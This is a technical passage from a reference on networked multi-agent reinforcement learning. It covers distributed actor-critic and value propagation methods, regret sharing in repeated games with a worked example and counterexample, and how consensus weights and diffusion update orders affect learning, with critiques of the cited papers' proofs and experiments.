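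This works because agent i can compute its own part of the gradient from the team's Q-values and its own policy, as Zhang and colleagues proved. The gradient is the direction in which changing the policy raises the team's reward fastest. Agent i doesn't need the other agents' policies or rewards, but it does need their actions, including those of agents it has no link to.

### Three speeds and one theorem

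The critic estimates the value of the current policy, so the policy must not change too quickly. In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues set the critic's step size α to 1/t^0.65 and the policy's step size η to 1/t^0.85 at step t. After 100,000 steps, the policy's step size is a tenth of the critic's, and the ratio keeps falling. As a result, the critic's estimates can almost converge before the policy changes much.

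Averaging is faster than either because its weights don't shrink. It therefore automatically meets the condition that QD-learning meets by choosing two exponents. In the two-agent example, equal weights bring both estimates to the same number after every trial.

The convergence theorem has two parts, both for linear critics. If the policies are fixed, every agent's critic converges with probability 1 to the same parameters, the ones a single learner would find if it could see the team's average reward. If the policies change too, they converge to a stable point where the estimated gradient is zero. When the critic's formula fits the true values well, that point is close to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. A much better policy may exist elsewhere, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

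A linear critic has the form Q(s, a; ω) = ω · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a fixed list of numbers describing the state and the joint action. In the 20-agent test, Zhang and colleagues used ten such numbers in place of 21 million table entries, and every observation improved the estimates for many combinations of state and joint action at once. Because the critic is linear, averaging two agents' parameters ω produces exactly the average of their value functions.

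This is not true of neural networks in general. For example, suppose two agents each use a tiny network that computes u × v × x, one with u = v = 2 and the other with u = v = −2. Both networks compute 4x, but averaging their parameters gives u = v = 0, so the averaged network returns 0 for every input. Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear formulas can also fail to converge, even with a single learner.

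A linear critic requires someone to choose the features φ, and it can't represent anything those features leave out. All agents must use the same features.

In the 20-agent test, the networked agents reached the same long-run reward as a central learner that saw every reward, though their value estimates took longer to settle. Zhang and colleagues also tried small neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, on a navigation task in which ten agents each head for their own landmark and lose reward when they collide. The agents' reward came close to that of the central version, but they learned slightly more slowly. These comparisons measure what a team loses by working through a network, but not what it gains over agents that never communicate.

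They also tested a second version of the algorithm, which learns the simpler state value V(s). An agent using only its own reward would then calculate the wrong advantage, so each agent also learns a formula for the team's average reward and combines it with its neighbours' formulas. In the two-agent example, the first agent would receive a reward of 0 but adjust its policy using the team average of 5. This version does not need to know the next joint action to update, and in the navigation task it seemed to earn more reward, with less variation between runs.

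### Why not just send the rewards?

If every agent can see everyone's actions, sending the rewards as well might seem simpler, because each agent could then compute the team average directly and would have nothing to fuse.

Fusion does not necessarily save bandwidth. The 20-agent network had 38 links, so sending ten parameters both ways over each link takes 760 numbers per step, while delivering each of the 20 rewards to the 19 other agents takes at least 380. Fusion is still useful because parameters only go to direct neighbours, over whatever links are working, whereas rewards have to travel over several links to reach everyone, which takes time and needs dependable routes. Agents may also want to keep their rewards private. If neither reason applies, sharing rewards is worth trying first, since it eliminates the error from disagreement.

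### Value propagation: learning from old data

The networked actor-critic learns only from data generated by its current policies, and discards each observation after one use. *Value Propagation for Decentralized Networked Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Mannor and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that can reuse old data and works with discounted rewards, and gives its convergence rate with neural networks.

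It adds a small bonus, with weight λ, for keeping the policies random. At the best policy, the following should then hold for every action, including those the agents rarely take:

V(s) = average reward + γ E[V(s′)] − λ Σ log π_i(a_i | s)

Here E is the average over possible next states. The reward plus the discounted next value never exceeds V(s). The further this sum falls below V(s) for an action, the lower that action's probability, and the logarithm term makes up the difference. Because the equation does not depend on who chose the action or when, agents can store past steps in a buffer and train on them repeatedly. They adjust their policies and value functions to reduce the squared difference between the equation's two sides.

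Each agent keeps its own copy of the value function V and combines it with its neighbours' copies, without sharing its policy or rewards. It does the same with a helper function, which lets it train on one observed next state. Without the helper, the squared difference would need two independent next states. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how strongly the helper counts, with bias remaining if it is too low and noise increasing if it is too high.

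Qu and colleagues proved that the method approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at a rate of 1/T over T training steps. As with the actor-critic, that point may not be the best policy. This rate requires batches of √T observations, so 10,000 steps use a million observations, counting repeats. The networks must also be smooth, and each agent must solve for the helper function quite accurately at every step.

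Agents that choose independently can satisfy the equation exactly only if the team's value is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent's action. This isn't the case in a task where two agents must match each other's choice, so there the method can only make the violation small. The printed algorithm also differs from the stated goal. It has each agent shrink its own squared difference, while the goal is to shrink the square of the team's average difference. The two agree when the helper setting is 1. At lower settings, including the 0.1 and 0.01 that worked best, the algorithm also pushes agents with different rewards towards their own interests.

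Unlike the earlier studies, this one included agents that don't communicate. On a navigation task with 8 or 16 agents, value propagation learned much faster than the same algorithm without links. It also outperformed independent Q-learning and Zhang and colleagues' actor-critic, perhaps because it reuses data. When policies received only the positions of the agent and its neighbours, value propagation did worse, but still better than the unlinked agents that saw everything.

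The linked agents' advantage over unlinked agents probably comes partly from a different objective rather than better learning. The score was the reward averaged over all agents, which only the linked agents were trying to maximise. A collision reduces the reward of each of the two agents by 1. An unlinked agent's objective includes only its own loss, while a linked agent's includes the full loss of 2. This change of objective benefits a team but would not benefit agents with separate interests.

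### Neural critics that can be averaged

*Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (Dai, Mo and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural critic that avoids the problem with averaging weights. All agents start with identical networks, each with one hidden layer and fixed output weights. If an update moves any hidden weights too far from their starting values, the agent brings them back to within a small distance of those values. If the layer is wide enough, a network that stays this close to its start behaves almost like a linear formula, so averaging the weights comes close to averaging the value functions. But the features no longer have to be chosen by hand for each combination of actions.

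The network has a separate block of neurons for each agent's action, so its size grows in proportion to the number of agents rather than exponentially. In the critic step, each agent averages its neighbours' old weights and adds a correction from its own reward, so this is a consensus strategy, like QD-learning. The agents repeat this step many times with their policies fixed, average their weights over the repetitions, and then update their policies. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the policy nearly fixed by using two shrinking step sizes.

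Dai and colleagues proved global convergence, meaning that the policies approach the best achievable team reward rather than a local optimum. Communication links may be one-way and change over time, as long as the links that appear within each fixed period together connect all the agents. In a simulated robot path-planning task, the team performed nearly as well as a centralised algorithm. However, each agent must see the full state and every agent's actions, and the proof applies to wide neural networks whose weights barely change during training, unlike those of most networks used in practice.

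### Doing without the global state

*Distributed scalable coupled policy algorithm for networked multi-agent reinforcement learning* drops the requirement that agents see everything by assuming more about the environment. Each agent has a local state that changes only through its own actions, and its reward depends only on the states and actions of itself and its direct neighbours. The team's Q-value is then exactly the average of local Q-values, each involving one agent and its neighbours. To improve its policy, an agent needs only the local Q-values of agents within a few links.

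The policies are "coupled" because each depends on the policy parameters of nearby agents as well as its own. An agent records nearby states and actions once, at a random time, then adds up nearby rewards for a random number of further steps. The chance that it is still adding rewards after τ steps is γ^(τ/2), and it multiplies the reward at that step by another γ^(τ/2), which on average gives the correct discount, γ^τ. The agent waits a finite number of steps, about 18 on average when γ is 0.9.

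The agents exchange policy parameters with their direct neighbours, along with running estimates of the parameters of agents further away. No agent stores or fuses a value function. Under the paper's assumptions, these estimates converge to the true parameters and the gradient of the team's reward goes to zero. This guarantees a stationary point, which is a weaker result than the one for neural critics.

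The method scales well in how much each agent must observe, but less well in how much it must send, because each message includes estimates for every agent in the team. The assumption about local states also rules out many shared environments. It suits the paper's example of radio transmitters, where each transmitter controls its own power level and affects only its neighbours' rewards, but not traffic signals, which the paper also mentions as a motivation, because cars that leave one junction join the queue at the next.

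## Sharing regrets in a repeated game, step by step

Similar players in a game can pool their regrets, although they have no team value to assemble. Gharehshiran and colleagues based their algorithm for this on regret matching, a learning rule from the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. A player following the rule either repeats its last action or switches to another, and the more it regrets not having played an action, the more likely it is to switch to that action.

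Each player keeps a table of regrets, where r(i, j) is its average regret for playing action i instead of action j. A player with ten actions sends 90 numbers, regardless of how many players are in the game.

### What each player can see

How a player fills in its table depends on what it observes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues considered three settings. In the simplest, every player knows its own payoff function and sees everyone's action after each round, so it can calculate the exact payoff each alternative action would have given.

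In another setting, players see only their neighbours' actions. Each payoff has a local part, which depends on the neighbours, and a global part, which depends on everyone else. A player calculates its local regrets exactly and estimates its global regrets from the payoffs it receives. Krishnamurthy and colleagues applied this method to sensors that decide in each round whether to switch on or save power. The sensors fuse their estimates of the quantity they measure, but not their regrets.

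Players fuse their regrets only in the setting where groups of players have the same payoff function, and there too every player sees all the actions. Gharehshiran and colleagues' algorithm drops that requirement, so a player needs only its own payoffs and its neighbours' tables. However, the player never learns directly what payoff another action would have given.

### The three steps of a round

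**Choosing an action.** Suppose a player has A actions and played i in the last round. It switches to action j with probability

p(j) = (1 − δ) × min{ r⁺(i, j)/μ, 1/A } + δ/A

and otherwise repeats i. Here r⁺ is the regret if it is positive and zero if it is not. The exploration factor δ makes the player try every action now and then. The constant μ creates inertia, because a larger μ makes switching rarer. It must exceed A times the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs.

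With two actions, payoffs from 1 to 6, μ = 11 and δ = 0.15, a regret of 2.2 gives a switching probability of 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.075 = 0.245. If the regret is zero or negative, the switching probability is just the exploration term, 0.075.

**Updating the regrets.** The player receives a payoff u and uses it to build a table F of new evidence. For two different actions i and j, the entry is

- f(i, j) = −u if it played i,
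- f(i, j) = u × p(i)/p(j) if it played j,
- f(i, j) = 0 if it played something else.

The player can't see what j would have paid in a round when it played i, so it borrows the payoffs from rounds when it did play j. The ratio p(i)/p(j) corrects for how often it plays each. If the other players' actions are held fixed, f(i, j) averages p(i) times the payoff difference between j and i, which is the correct regret. The player then moves its fused table R̄ a small step towards the new evidence:

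R ← R̄ + ε (F − R̄)

The step size ε is constant, so old rounds gradually lose their influence.

**Fusing.** Each player sends R to its neighbours and fuses their tables with its own to get a new R̄. Like the networked actor-critic, this is a diffusion strategy. The weight matrix is

W = I + εC

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. C is symmetric and its rows sum to zero. Its off-diagonal entries are positive for linked players and zero for the rest, and no entry exceeds 1 in size.

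Implementers are better off using the fusion formula from the paper's main text, because the last line of the printed pseudocode averages the old fused tables instead of the new ones. With that line, tables that started at zero would stay at zero.

### One round, worked through

Gharehshiran and colleagues tested the algorithm on a game with three agents and two actions. Agents 1 and 2 share regrets, while agent 3 has no links. Each cell lists the payoffs of agents 1, 2 and 3:

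| Actions of agents 1 and 2 | Agent 3 plays 1 | Agent 3 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 2, 5 | 1, 1, 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3, 6, 4 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 2 and 1 | 6, 3, 4 | 4, 1, 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 4, 6 | 6, 6, 4 |

The game is symmetric between agents 1 and 2. Suppose that in the first round, when every action has probability 1/2, the agents play actions 1, 2 and 1. Agent 1 earns 3 and agent 2 earns 6. All regrets start at zero, the step size is 0.01, and C has 0.25 for the link between the two agents and −0.25 on the diagonal. W then weights each agent's own table by 0.9975 and its neighbour's by 0.0025.

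| | Agent 1, r(1, 2) | Agent 1, r(2, 1) | Agent 2, r(1, 2) | Agent 2, r(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence F | −3 | 3 | 6 | −6 |
| After the update | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| After fusion | −0.029775 | 0.029775 | 0.059775 | −0.059775 |

Diagonal entries are always zero. Fusion moves each of the other entries by 0.000225, which is 0.0025 times the gap of 0.09 between the agents.

Had agent 1 played action 2, it would have earned 4 instead of 3, so its true regret for that round was +1. If every player could see all actions, agent 1 would have entered +1 immediately. Here it enters −3, which has the wrong sign, and with δ = 0.15 it repeats action 1 in the next round with probability 0.925.

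Agent 1 finds the mistake by exploring. Suppose the other agents keep playing the same actions and agent 1 stays at these probabilities. In about one round in 13 it tries action 2, earns 4 and records 4 × 0.925/0.075, or about 49. In the other rounds it records −3. The average is 0.925, which is correct, because agent 1 plays action 1 in 92.5 per cent of rounds and loses 1 each time. But the average takes a long time to become reliable because it combines many small negative numbers with a few very large positive ones, and this noise is the best reason for pooling regrets.

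### How much a neighbour counts

According to the paper's text, each agent in this game puts a weight of 1/4 on its neighbour's information and 3/4 on its own. The formula for W gives the neighbour's information a weight of 0.0025 per round, a hundredth of the 1/4 in the text. Neither figure is the neighbour's long-run influence, because the agents fuse their information repeatedly.

To find the long-run influence, replace R̄ in the update with R + εCR:

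R ← R + ε (F − R + CR) − ε² CR

For a small step size the last term is negligible. If one unit of time is 1/ε rounds, and H is the average of the noisy evidence F, the tables follow

dR/dt = H − R + CR

In this equation H pulls in new evidence, −R is the forgetting, and CR pulls linked agents together. For a constant H, the two agents' tables stop moving when

0 = H₁ − R₁ + (R₂ − R₁)/4
0 = H₂ − R₂ + (R₁ − R₂)/4

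Agent 1's table settles at R₁ = (5/6) H₁ + (1/6) H₂, where H₁ is its own regret and H₂ is its neighbour's.

If the two agents' errors are independent and equally large, this mild form of sharing reduces the variance of the noise by a sixth. Setting the link in C to 1, the most the conditions allow, would reduce it by a third. If the agents instead put a weight of 1/4 on each other in every round, each agent's table would settle at about 51 per cent of its own regret and 49 per cent of its neighbour's, and the variance would fall by almost half. Someone trying to reproduce the experiment would need to know whether the simulation used the mild form or applied the 1/4 weight in every round.

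### The convergence theorem

The theorem is about what happens when all agents follow the algorithm in a game that doesn't change. For any tolerance, however small, some upper limit on exploration exists such that, if δ is positive but below it, two results hold as the step size goes to zero and the play goes on long enough:

- Every entry of every agent's regret table falls to within the tolerance of zero or below.
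- The frequencies of joint actions, with recent rounds counting for more, approach the set of correlated equilibria to within the tolerance.

The frequencies can keep moving within that set, so the agents might not settle on one equilibrium. With full observation, Krishnamurthy and colleagues state the same result without exploration and with a tolerance of zero.

Gharehshiran and colleagues restrict the agents to a symmetric game, so linked agents have the same payoff function. They note that the method also extends to several groups with symmetry within each group, as in the three-agent example. The section on choosing neighbours covers whether this kind of similarity is enough.

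The theorem gives no formula for the limit on exploration, and in practice that limit may be very low. For example, with δ = 0.15 and μ just above 10, if agent 1 in the three-agent game has a regret of 0.4 for playing action 1 instead of action 2, it switches from 1 to 2 with probability 0.85 × 0.04 + 0.075 = 0.109. It switches back with probability 0.075, so in the long run it plays action 1 in 0.075/(0.075 + 0.109), or about 41 per cent, of rounds. Action 2's payoff is always at least 1 higher, so the agent's average regret can't settle below 0.4, even with very small steps.

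The proof's formula for long-run play gives action 1 a share of only 7.5 per cent. That would be correct if the agent switched back immediately after each exploratory move, but the rule's inertia makes it stay longer. The error doesn't rule out convergence for a sufficiently small δ, but it does make low regret harder to achieve. Cutting exploration tenfold, to 0.015, only halves the minimum regret to about 0.2, while the largest possible ratio p(i)/p(j) rises from about 12 to 132, which makes the evidence much noisier.

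A constant step size also lets the agents follow a changing game. In their 2014 monograph, Krishnamurthy and colleagues claimed that play tracks the equilibria even if the game changes as fast as the agents adapt. In a later version, Gharehshiran and colleagues claimed more cautiously that regrets keep up at that speed but play stays near equilibrium only if the game changes more slowly. Their caution is justified because the set of equilibria can jump from one round to the next, while a running record of play changes gradually.

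### When fused regrets hide real ones

The theorem's first result is about the tables the agents keep, which are fused after sharing. A low fused regret doesn't guarantee that the agent's own regret is low. If agent 1's own regret for some pair of actions is +1 and its neighbour's is −5, agent 1's fused entry settles at 5/6 − 5/6 = 0, even though agent 1 is losing 1 a round on average.

This matters for the second result, which rests on the claim that play approaches correlated equilibrium if and only if the regrets fall to zero or below. This claim follows directly from the definition of regret when agents don't share, but not when they fuse their tables. In their appendix, Gharehshiran and colleagues give no separate proof for fused tables and refer readers to a "somewhat similar proof" in earlier work. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove the claim for the setting without sharing and say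 that a similar argument covers the others.

It doesn't carry over, as the traffic game from the beginning of this reference shows. The game is symmetric, so it meets the condition for sharing. A driver who goes earns 2 if the other waits and −10 if the other goes; a driver who waits earns −1 or 0. Solving the limit equation with the same link of 1/4 and exploration close to zero gives the following stable state:

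| | First driver | Second driver |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds spent waiting | 40% | 94% |
| Own regret for waiting instead of going | 0.91 | −4.53 |
| Fused regret for waiting instead of going | 0 | −3.62 |
| Own regret for going instead of waiting | −1.36 | 0.27 |
| Fused regret for going instead of waiting | −1.09 | 0 |

All the fused regrets are zero or negative, as the first result requires. But the play is not a correlated equilibrium, because the first driver earns about 0.42 per round and would earn 1.32, or 0.91 more, by always going.

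The second driver's regret about waiting is strongly negative, and rightly so, because the first driver often goes and the penalty for a crash is 10. When the second driver shares this regret, it cancels out the first driver's well-founded regret about waiting. After the first driver tries waiting, almost nothing pushes it back to going. Without sharing, the regret of 0.91 would stay in the first driver's table, and that driver would learn to go.

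So the second half of the theorem fails for this game, although the first half holds. The agents have identical payoff functions but are in opposite situations, and a table of average regrets doesn't record the situation each regret came from. Sharing regrets is riskiest in games where players do best by taking different actions, such as drivers at a crossing or sensors that take turns to sleep.

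The same cancellation cannot happen if linked agents' regrets for each pair of actions always have the same sign. With the link of 1/4, if an agent's fused regret is below some small number, its own regret is then below 1.2 times that number. A designer can check the payoff table for this same-sign condition before connecting the agents. If the table is unknown, each agent can keep an unfused copy of its regrets and compare it with the fused regrets as it learns.

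### Does sharing make learning faster?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues wrote that fusing regrets "provably leads to faster coordination among agents". Their theorem proves convergence but gives no rate, so it cannot show that one method is faster than another. Gharehshiran and colleagues later explained that a rate is hard to derive because an agent doesn't know the strategies behind the other players' actions, so the same regrets can develop along many different paths. They used simulation instead.

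The 2014 proof contains something close to an argument about speed. It tracks the sum of the squares of all positive regrets in a group. Forgetting shrinks this sum, and regret matching adds nothing to it on average, because the player's moves between actions balance out. Averaging can shrink the sum further but never increase it, because two unequal positive regrets have a smaller sum of squares after they move closer together, and a neighbour's negative regret lowers a positive one. In the limit equation, sharing therefore makes the fused regrets fall at least as fast as regrets would without sharing, given the same starting tables. In the traffic game, though, a neighbour's negative regret hides the first driver's loss, so a faster fall in regrets doesn't necessarily mean that the drivers learn faster.

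Gharehshiran and colleagues simulated the three-agent game 100 times with δ = 0.15 and a step size of 0.01. They compared this with Hart and Mas-Colell's method for players who see only their own payoffs, using the same constant step size and no sharing. For each agent, they took the square root of the sum of the squared positive entries in its regret table, and they used the largest of the three results as the distance to equilibrium. The average distance fell faster with sharing, especially early on.

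This result may be misleading because the measure uses the tables the agents learn from, which are fused in one method and unfused in the other. Averaging makes noisy tables smoother, so the measured distance could fall even if the agents played no better. A fairer measure would calculate every agent's true regrets from the record of joint actions and the payoff table, then apply the same formula to both methods. The experimenters knew all the payoffs, so they could have done this.

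The game also can't show the problem of hidden regret, because action 2 gives agents 1 and 2 a higher payoff than action 1 whatever anyone else does. Neither agent's regret for playing 1 instead of 2 can be negative, so neither can cancel the other's. Once both play 2, agent 3 does best with action 1, which leaves a single correlated equilibrium with payoffs of 4, 4 and 6. The linked agents don't have to coordinate to find it.

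The reported curve is also hard to reconcile with the printed settings. Gharehshiran and colleagues say the distance falls steadily under sharing, but the algorithm starts with every regret at zero, which makes the distance zero, so it would have to rise before it could fall. At this level of exploration, the distance should also end no lower than about 0.4. The plot may leave out the earliest rounds or use a different starting point. Until someone repeats the test with regrets calculated from play, it gives only weak evidence that sharing helps, and no evidence about games in which the linked agents need to act differently.

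### Agents that become alike without sharing

Linked agents can end up with similar regrets for reasons other than the link. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that regrets can become alike even when agents share no regrets, value estimates or policies. The paper studied large populations arranged on a network that determines only who plays whom. Each agent plays two-player games against members of neighbouring populations, and all agents in a population have the same payoffs and opponents.

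Their agents use smooth regret matching, which keeps one regret per action, measured against what the agent's current policy earns. An agent averages these regrets over all past rounds and chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(λR), where R is the action's average regret and λ sets how strongly the agent favours actions with high regret. Unlike in Gharehshiran and colleagues' rule, the agent's previous action has no special role.

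With very many opponents, luck in individual encounters averages out, and every agent in a population learns from the same average feedback r̄. Its regret then follows

dR/dt = (r̄ − R)/t

Subtracting this equation for one agent from the same equation for another removes r̄. The gap D between the two agents then satisfies dD/dt = −D/t, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the variance within the population in proportion to 1/t². A gap of 10 at time 1 falls to 0.1 by time 100. The agents converge because they average the same evidence and their different starting points matter less over time.

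Agents with different policies don't have strictly identical regrets in a round, since each measures an action against its own policy's earnings. Hu and colleagues replace these individual regrets with the population's average. This doesn't change the policies under their choice rule, because an agent's earnings shift all its regrets by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

They also proved that the policies themselves converge in two broad classes of game, which is a stronger result than convergence of long-run frequencies. In weighted zero-sum games, where suitably weighted payoffs always add up to zero, the populations converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium. In this state, everyone chooses better actions more often but still sometimes chooses worse ones. In weighted potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from changing its policy,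 the populations converge to a connected set of such equilibria.

Simulations of six games, with 100 agents per population and 50 runs per setting, matched the predictions. Populations that started with more varied regrets took longer to become alike. In the battle of the sexes, a game in which two sides want to meet but prefer different places, the starting regrets influenced which equilibrium the populations reached.

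Regret sharing may still be useful despite these results, because Hu and colleagues' agents receive feedback already averaged over a whole population, which leaves little noise for sharing to remove. Gharehshiran and colleagues' agents instead learn from single noisy payoffs with a constant step size, so the noise never disappears. But similar regrets among linked agents are poor evidence that the link helped, because unlinked agents with the same opponents and payoffs can become just as similar.

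## Setting the weights and the order of the steps

In the regret-sharing game, each agent put a weight of only 0.0025 on its neighbour in every round, so its fused table stayed fairly close to its own regrets. Anyone who connects a group of agents has to choose these weights and decide whether the agents learn before or after they average. These choices affect how fast the agents agree, whose evidence counts most, and whether the estimates settle.

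### Weight rules on a line of three agents

Sayed (2013), in *Diffusion Adaptation over Networks*, lists several rules that depend only on who is linked to whom. Four of them are easy to compare on the earlier line of agents A–B–C, if each agent counts as a member of its own neighbourhood:

- The uniform rule gives every member of the neighbourhood the same weight.
- The relative-degree rule weights each member by the size of that member's own neighbourhood.
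- The Metropolis rule gives a neighbour a weight of 1 divided by the larger of the two agents' neighbourhood sizes, and the agent keeps the rest for itself.
- The Laplacian rule subtracts a small multiple of the graph's Laplacian from the identity matrix. The Laplacian has each agent's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for every link. Gharehshiran and colleagues' matrix I + εC has this form, and their settings give each neighbour 0.0025.

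| Rule | A's weights on A, B, C | B's weights on A, B, C | Second-largest eigenvalue | Rounds to cut disagreement to 1% | Influence of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.50 | 7 | 29%, 43%, 29% |
| Relative-degree | 2/5, 3/5, 0 | 2/7, 3/7, 2/7 | 0.40 | 6 | 24%, 51%, 24% |
| Metropolis | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 12 | 33% each |
| Laplacian, 0.0025 | 0.9975, 0.0025, 0 | 0.0025, 0.995, 0.0025 | 0.9975 | 1,840 | 33% each |

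An eigenvector is a pattern of estimates that averaging only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If all three agents agree, averaging changes nothing, so the eigenvalue of that pattern is 1. If A, B and C hold estimates of 1, 0 and −1, A's next estimate under the Metropolis rule is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3, and C's is −2/3. The eigenvalue of this pattern is therefore 2/3, and each round leaves two thirds of the gap between A and C. Every other kind of disagreement on this line fades faster. In any connected network, the second-largest eigenvalue modulus (its size, ignoring the sign) sets the long-run speed of agreement. On a line of ten agents it is 0.967 under the Metropolis rule, so cutting disagreement to 1 per cent of its initial size takes about 139 rounds, compared with 12 on the line of three.

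Agents keep receiving evidence as they learn, so a lasting difference between their rewards never quite disappears from their estimates. If they learn with step size α and then average, the fraction of the A–C difference that remains is λα/(1 − λ(1 − α)), where λ is the eigenvalue in the table. At α = 0.01, this is 1 per cent for the uniform rule, 2 per cent for Metropolis and 80 per cent for the small Laplacian term. The small Laplacian term therefore gives only partial sharing and would be a poor choice for a team that needs one common value.

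### Who counts for how much

The influence column comes from the left eigenvector π, whose entries satisfy πW = π and add up to one. Repeated averaging brings every agent's estimate to the sum, over all agents k, of π_k times agent k's starting estimate. The earlier example used the Metropolis weights, which brought starting estimates of 9, 3 and 0 to a shared value of 4. The uniform rule would bring them to 3.86.

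For all agents to have equal influence, the columns of the weight matrix must sum to one as well as the rows. Such a matrix is called "doubly stochastic". With two agents, where the first puts weight a on the second and the second puts weight b on the first, their influences are in the ratio b to a, according to *Diffusion Strategies Outperform Consensus Strategies for Distributed Estimation over Adaptive Networks* (Tu and Sayed, 2012). If a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the first agent has 80 per cent of the influence because it puts less weight on the second than the second puts on it.

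This can change a team's decision. Suppose an action gives A and C a reward of 3 each and B a reward of −5. The team's average reward is 1/3, so the action is better than doing nothing. Under the uniform rule, B's reward has a weight of three sevenths, so the agents' estimates settle near −0.43 and they reject the action.

Unequal step sizes have a similar effect. When averaging is fast compared with learning, agent k's influence on the common estimate is proportional to π_k times its step size. In a Q-table, an agent that visits an entry twice as often as another has about twice the influence on it, even with a doubly stochastic matrix.

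The Metropolis rule is a sensible default for teams because each agent needs to know only its neighbours' neighbourhood sizes. Another option is a larger Laplacian term. Subtracting half the Laplacian on this line matches the uniform rule's speed and keeps the influences equal, but B then ignores its own estimate when it averages. *A finite time analysis of distributed Q-learning* (2024) also assumes a symmetric, doubly stochastic matrix, which is hard to arrange when links work in only one direction. *Finite-Time Error Bounds for Distributed Linear Stochastic Approximation* (2021) gives error bounds for linear temporal-difference learning without double stochasticity, but convergence alone would not show that the agents reached the team average.

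Implementers should check whether a paper puts the weights an agent assigns in a row or a column of its matrix. Tu and Sayed use columns, so each column sums to one by definition. Copying their matrix into code that expects rows, without transposing it, can change every agent's influence.

### Weighting by noise

None of these rules account for the quality of each agent's evidence. Suppose A, B and C estimate the same quantity, but the noise variance of each observation is 1 for A and C and 5 for B. For small step sizes, the noise in the common estimate is proportional to the sum over agents k of π_k² times agent k's noise variance. That sum is 1.08 under the uniform rule, slightly worse than the 1 that A or C would get alone, and 0.78 under the Metropolis rule.

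Tu and Sayed proved the general version of this comparison, showing that with small enough steps, every agent gains from learning and then averaging if the sum is below its own noise variance.

Sayed recommends the relative-variance rule, which makes each weight proportional to the inverse of the noise variance when agents have the same step size and similar inputs. Here A would give itself 0.83 and B 0.17. The sum falls to 0.48, close to the best possible 0.45. If the agents don't know the variances, each agent can keep a running average of the squared distance between what a neighbour sends and its own previous estimate, and weight the neighbour by the inverse of that average.

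*Diffusion Adaptation over Networks under Imperfect Information Exchange and Non-stationary Data* (2011) found that, in simulations with 20 agents and noisy links, the relative-variance rule had lower steady error than the uniform and Metropolis rules. The version that estimated the variances had nearly as low an error but converged more slowly.

This rule suits agents that learn copies of the same task. In a team with private rewards, it would give an agent less weight because its rewards fluctuate, and the group would converge to the wrong average. The running distance also grows when a neighbour's task differs, so it measures task similarity as well as noise.

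### Learning first or averaging first

Let w_k be agent k's estimate and g_k(w) the correction that its latest evidence implies at the value w. Tu and Sayed compare three updates:

- Consensus: w_k ← Σ W(k, l) w_l + α g_k(w_k)
- Adapt-then-combine: w_k ← Σ W(k, l) [ w_l + α g_l(w_l) ]
- Combine-then-adapt: w̄_k = Σ W(k, l) w_l, and then w_k ← w̄_k + α g_k(w̄_k)

Adapt-then-combine and combine-then-adapt are the two diffusion strategies. All three updates need the same number of messages and the same amount of arithmetic.

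Suppose two agents have estimates of 4 and 8, observe 10 and 6, and use α = 0.1 with equal weights. Under consensus, both average to 6 and add a correction based on their old estimates, so the first reaches 6 + 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 6.6 and the second reaches 6 + 0.1 × (6 − 8) = 5.8. Under adapt-then-combine, they learn first, reaching 4.6 and 7.8, and then average to 6.2. Under combine-then-adapt, they average to 6 first and then learn, reaching 6.4 and 6.0.

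The consensus update applies a correction worked out at 4 to an estimate that has already moved to 6. With small steps this hardly matters. If each observation has a noise variance of 1 and the two agents keep averaging equally, their estimates settle at these variances:

| Step size | Alone | Adapt-then-combine | Combine-then-adapt | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
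| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 1.22 |

At a step size of 0.5, consensus has lost all the benefit of sharing, and at 0.8 it is worse than learning alone.

The two diffusion columns differ partly because they show estimates from different points in the cycle. Both strategies alternate between learning and averaging, but the combine-then-adapt column shows estimates just after a noisy observation, while the adapt-then-combine column shows them just after averaging. With either strategy, an agent that acts on its averaged estimate gets the accuracy in the adapt-then-combine column.

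Tu and Sayed proved that adapt-then-combine has the lowest average error across the network if the agents use the same step size and have similar inputs, and the weight matrix is symmetric or nearly so. In their simulation, 20 agents estimated ten coefficients. At a step size of 0.02, adapt-then-combine had the lowest error at every agent, and at 0.075 both diffusion strategies also converged faster than consensus.

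### Two stable agents that diverge together

Consensus can do more damage than adding noise. In Tu and Sayed's two-agent example, an agent working alone removes a fraction of its average error each round equal to its step size times the variance of its inputs. This fraction is 0.4 for one agent and 0.6 for the other, so they keep 60 and 40 per cent of their errors. Each agent puts a weight of 0.85 on the other and 0.15 on itself.

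For consensus, the matrix that carries the average errors from one round to the next has rows (−0.25, 0.85) and (0.85, −0.45). Its eigenvalues are 0.51 and −1.21. For adapt-then-combine the rows are (0.09, 0.34) and (0.51, 0.06), and the largest eigenvalue is 0.49. Here are the errors if the agents start one unit above and one unit below the true value:

| Round | Alone | Consensus | Adapt-then-combine |
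|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, −1.00 | 1.00, −1.00 | 1.00, −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60, −0.40 | −1.10, 1.30 | −0.25, 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.36, −0.16 | 1.38, −1.52 | 0.13, −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.22, −0.06 | −1.64, 1.86 | −0.02, 0.06 |

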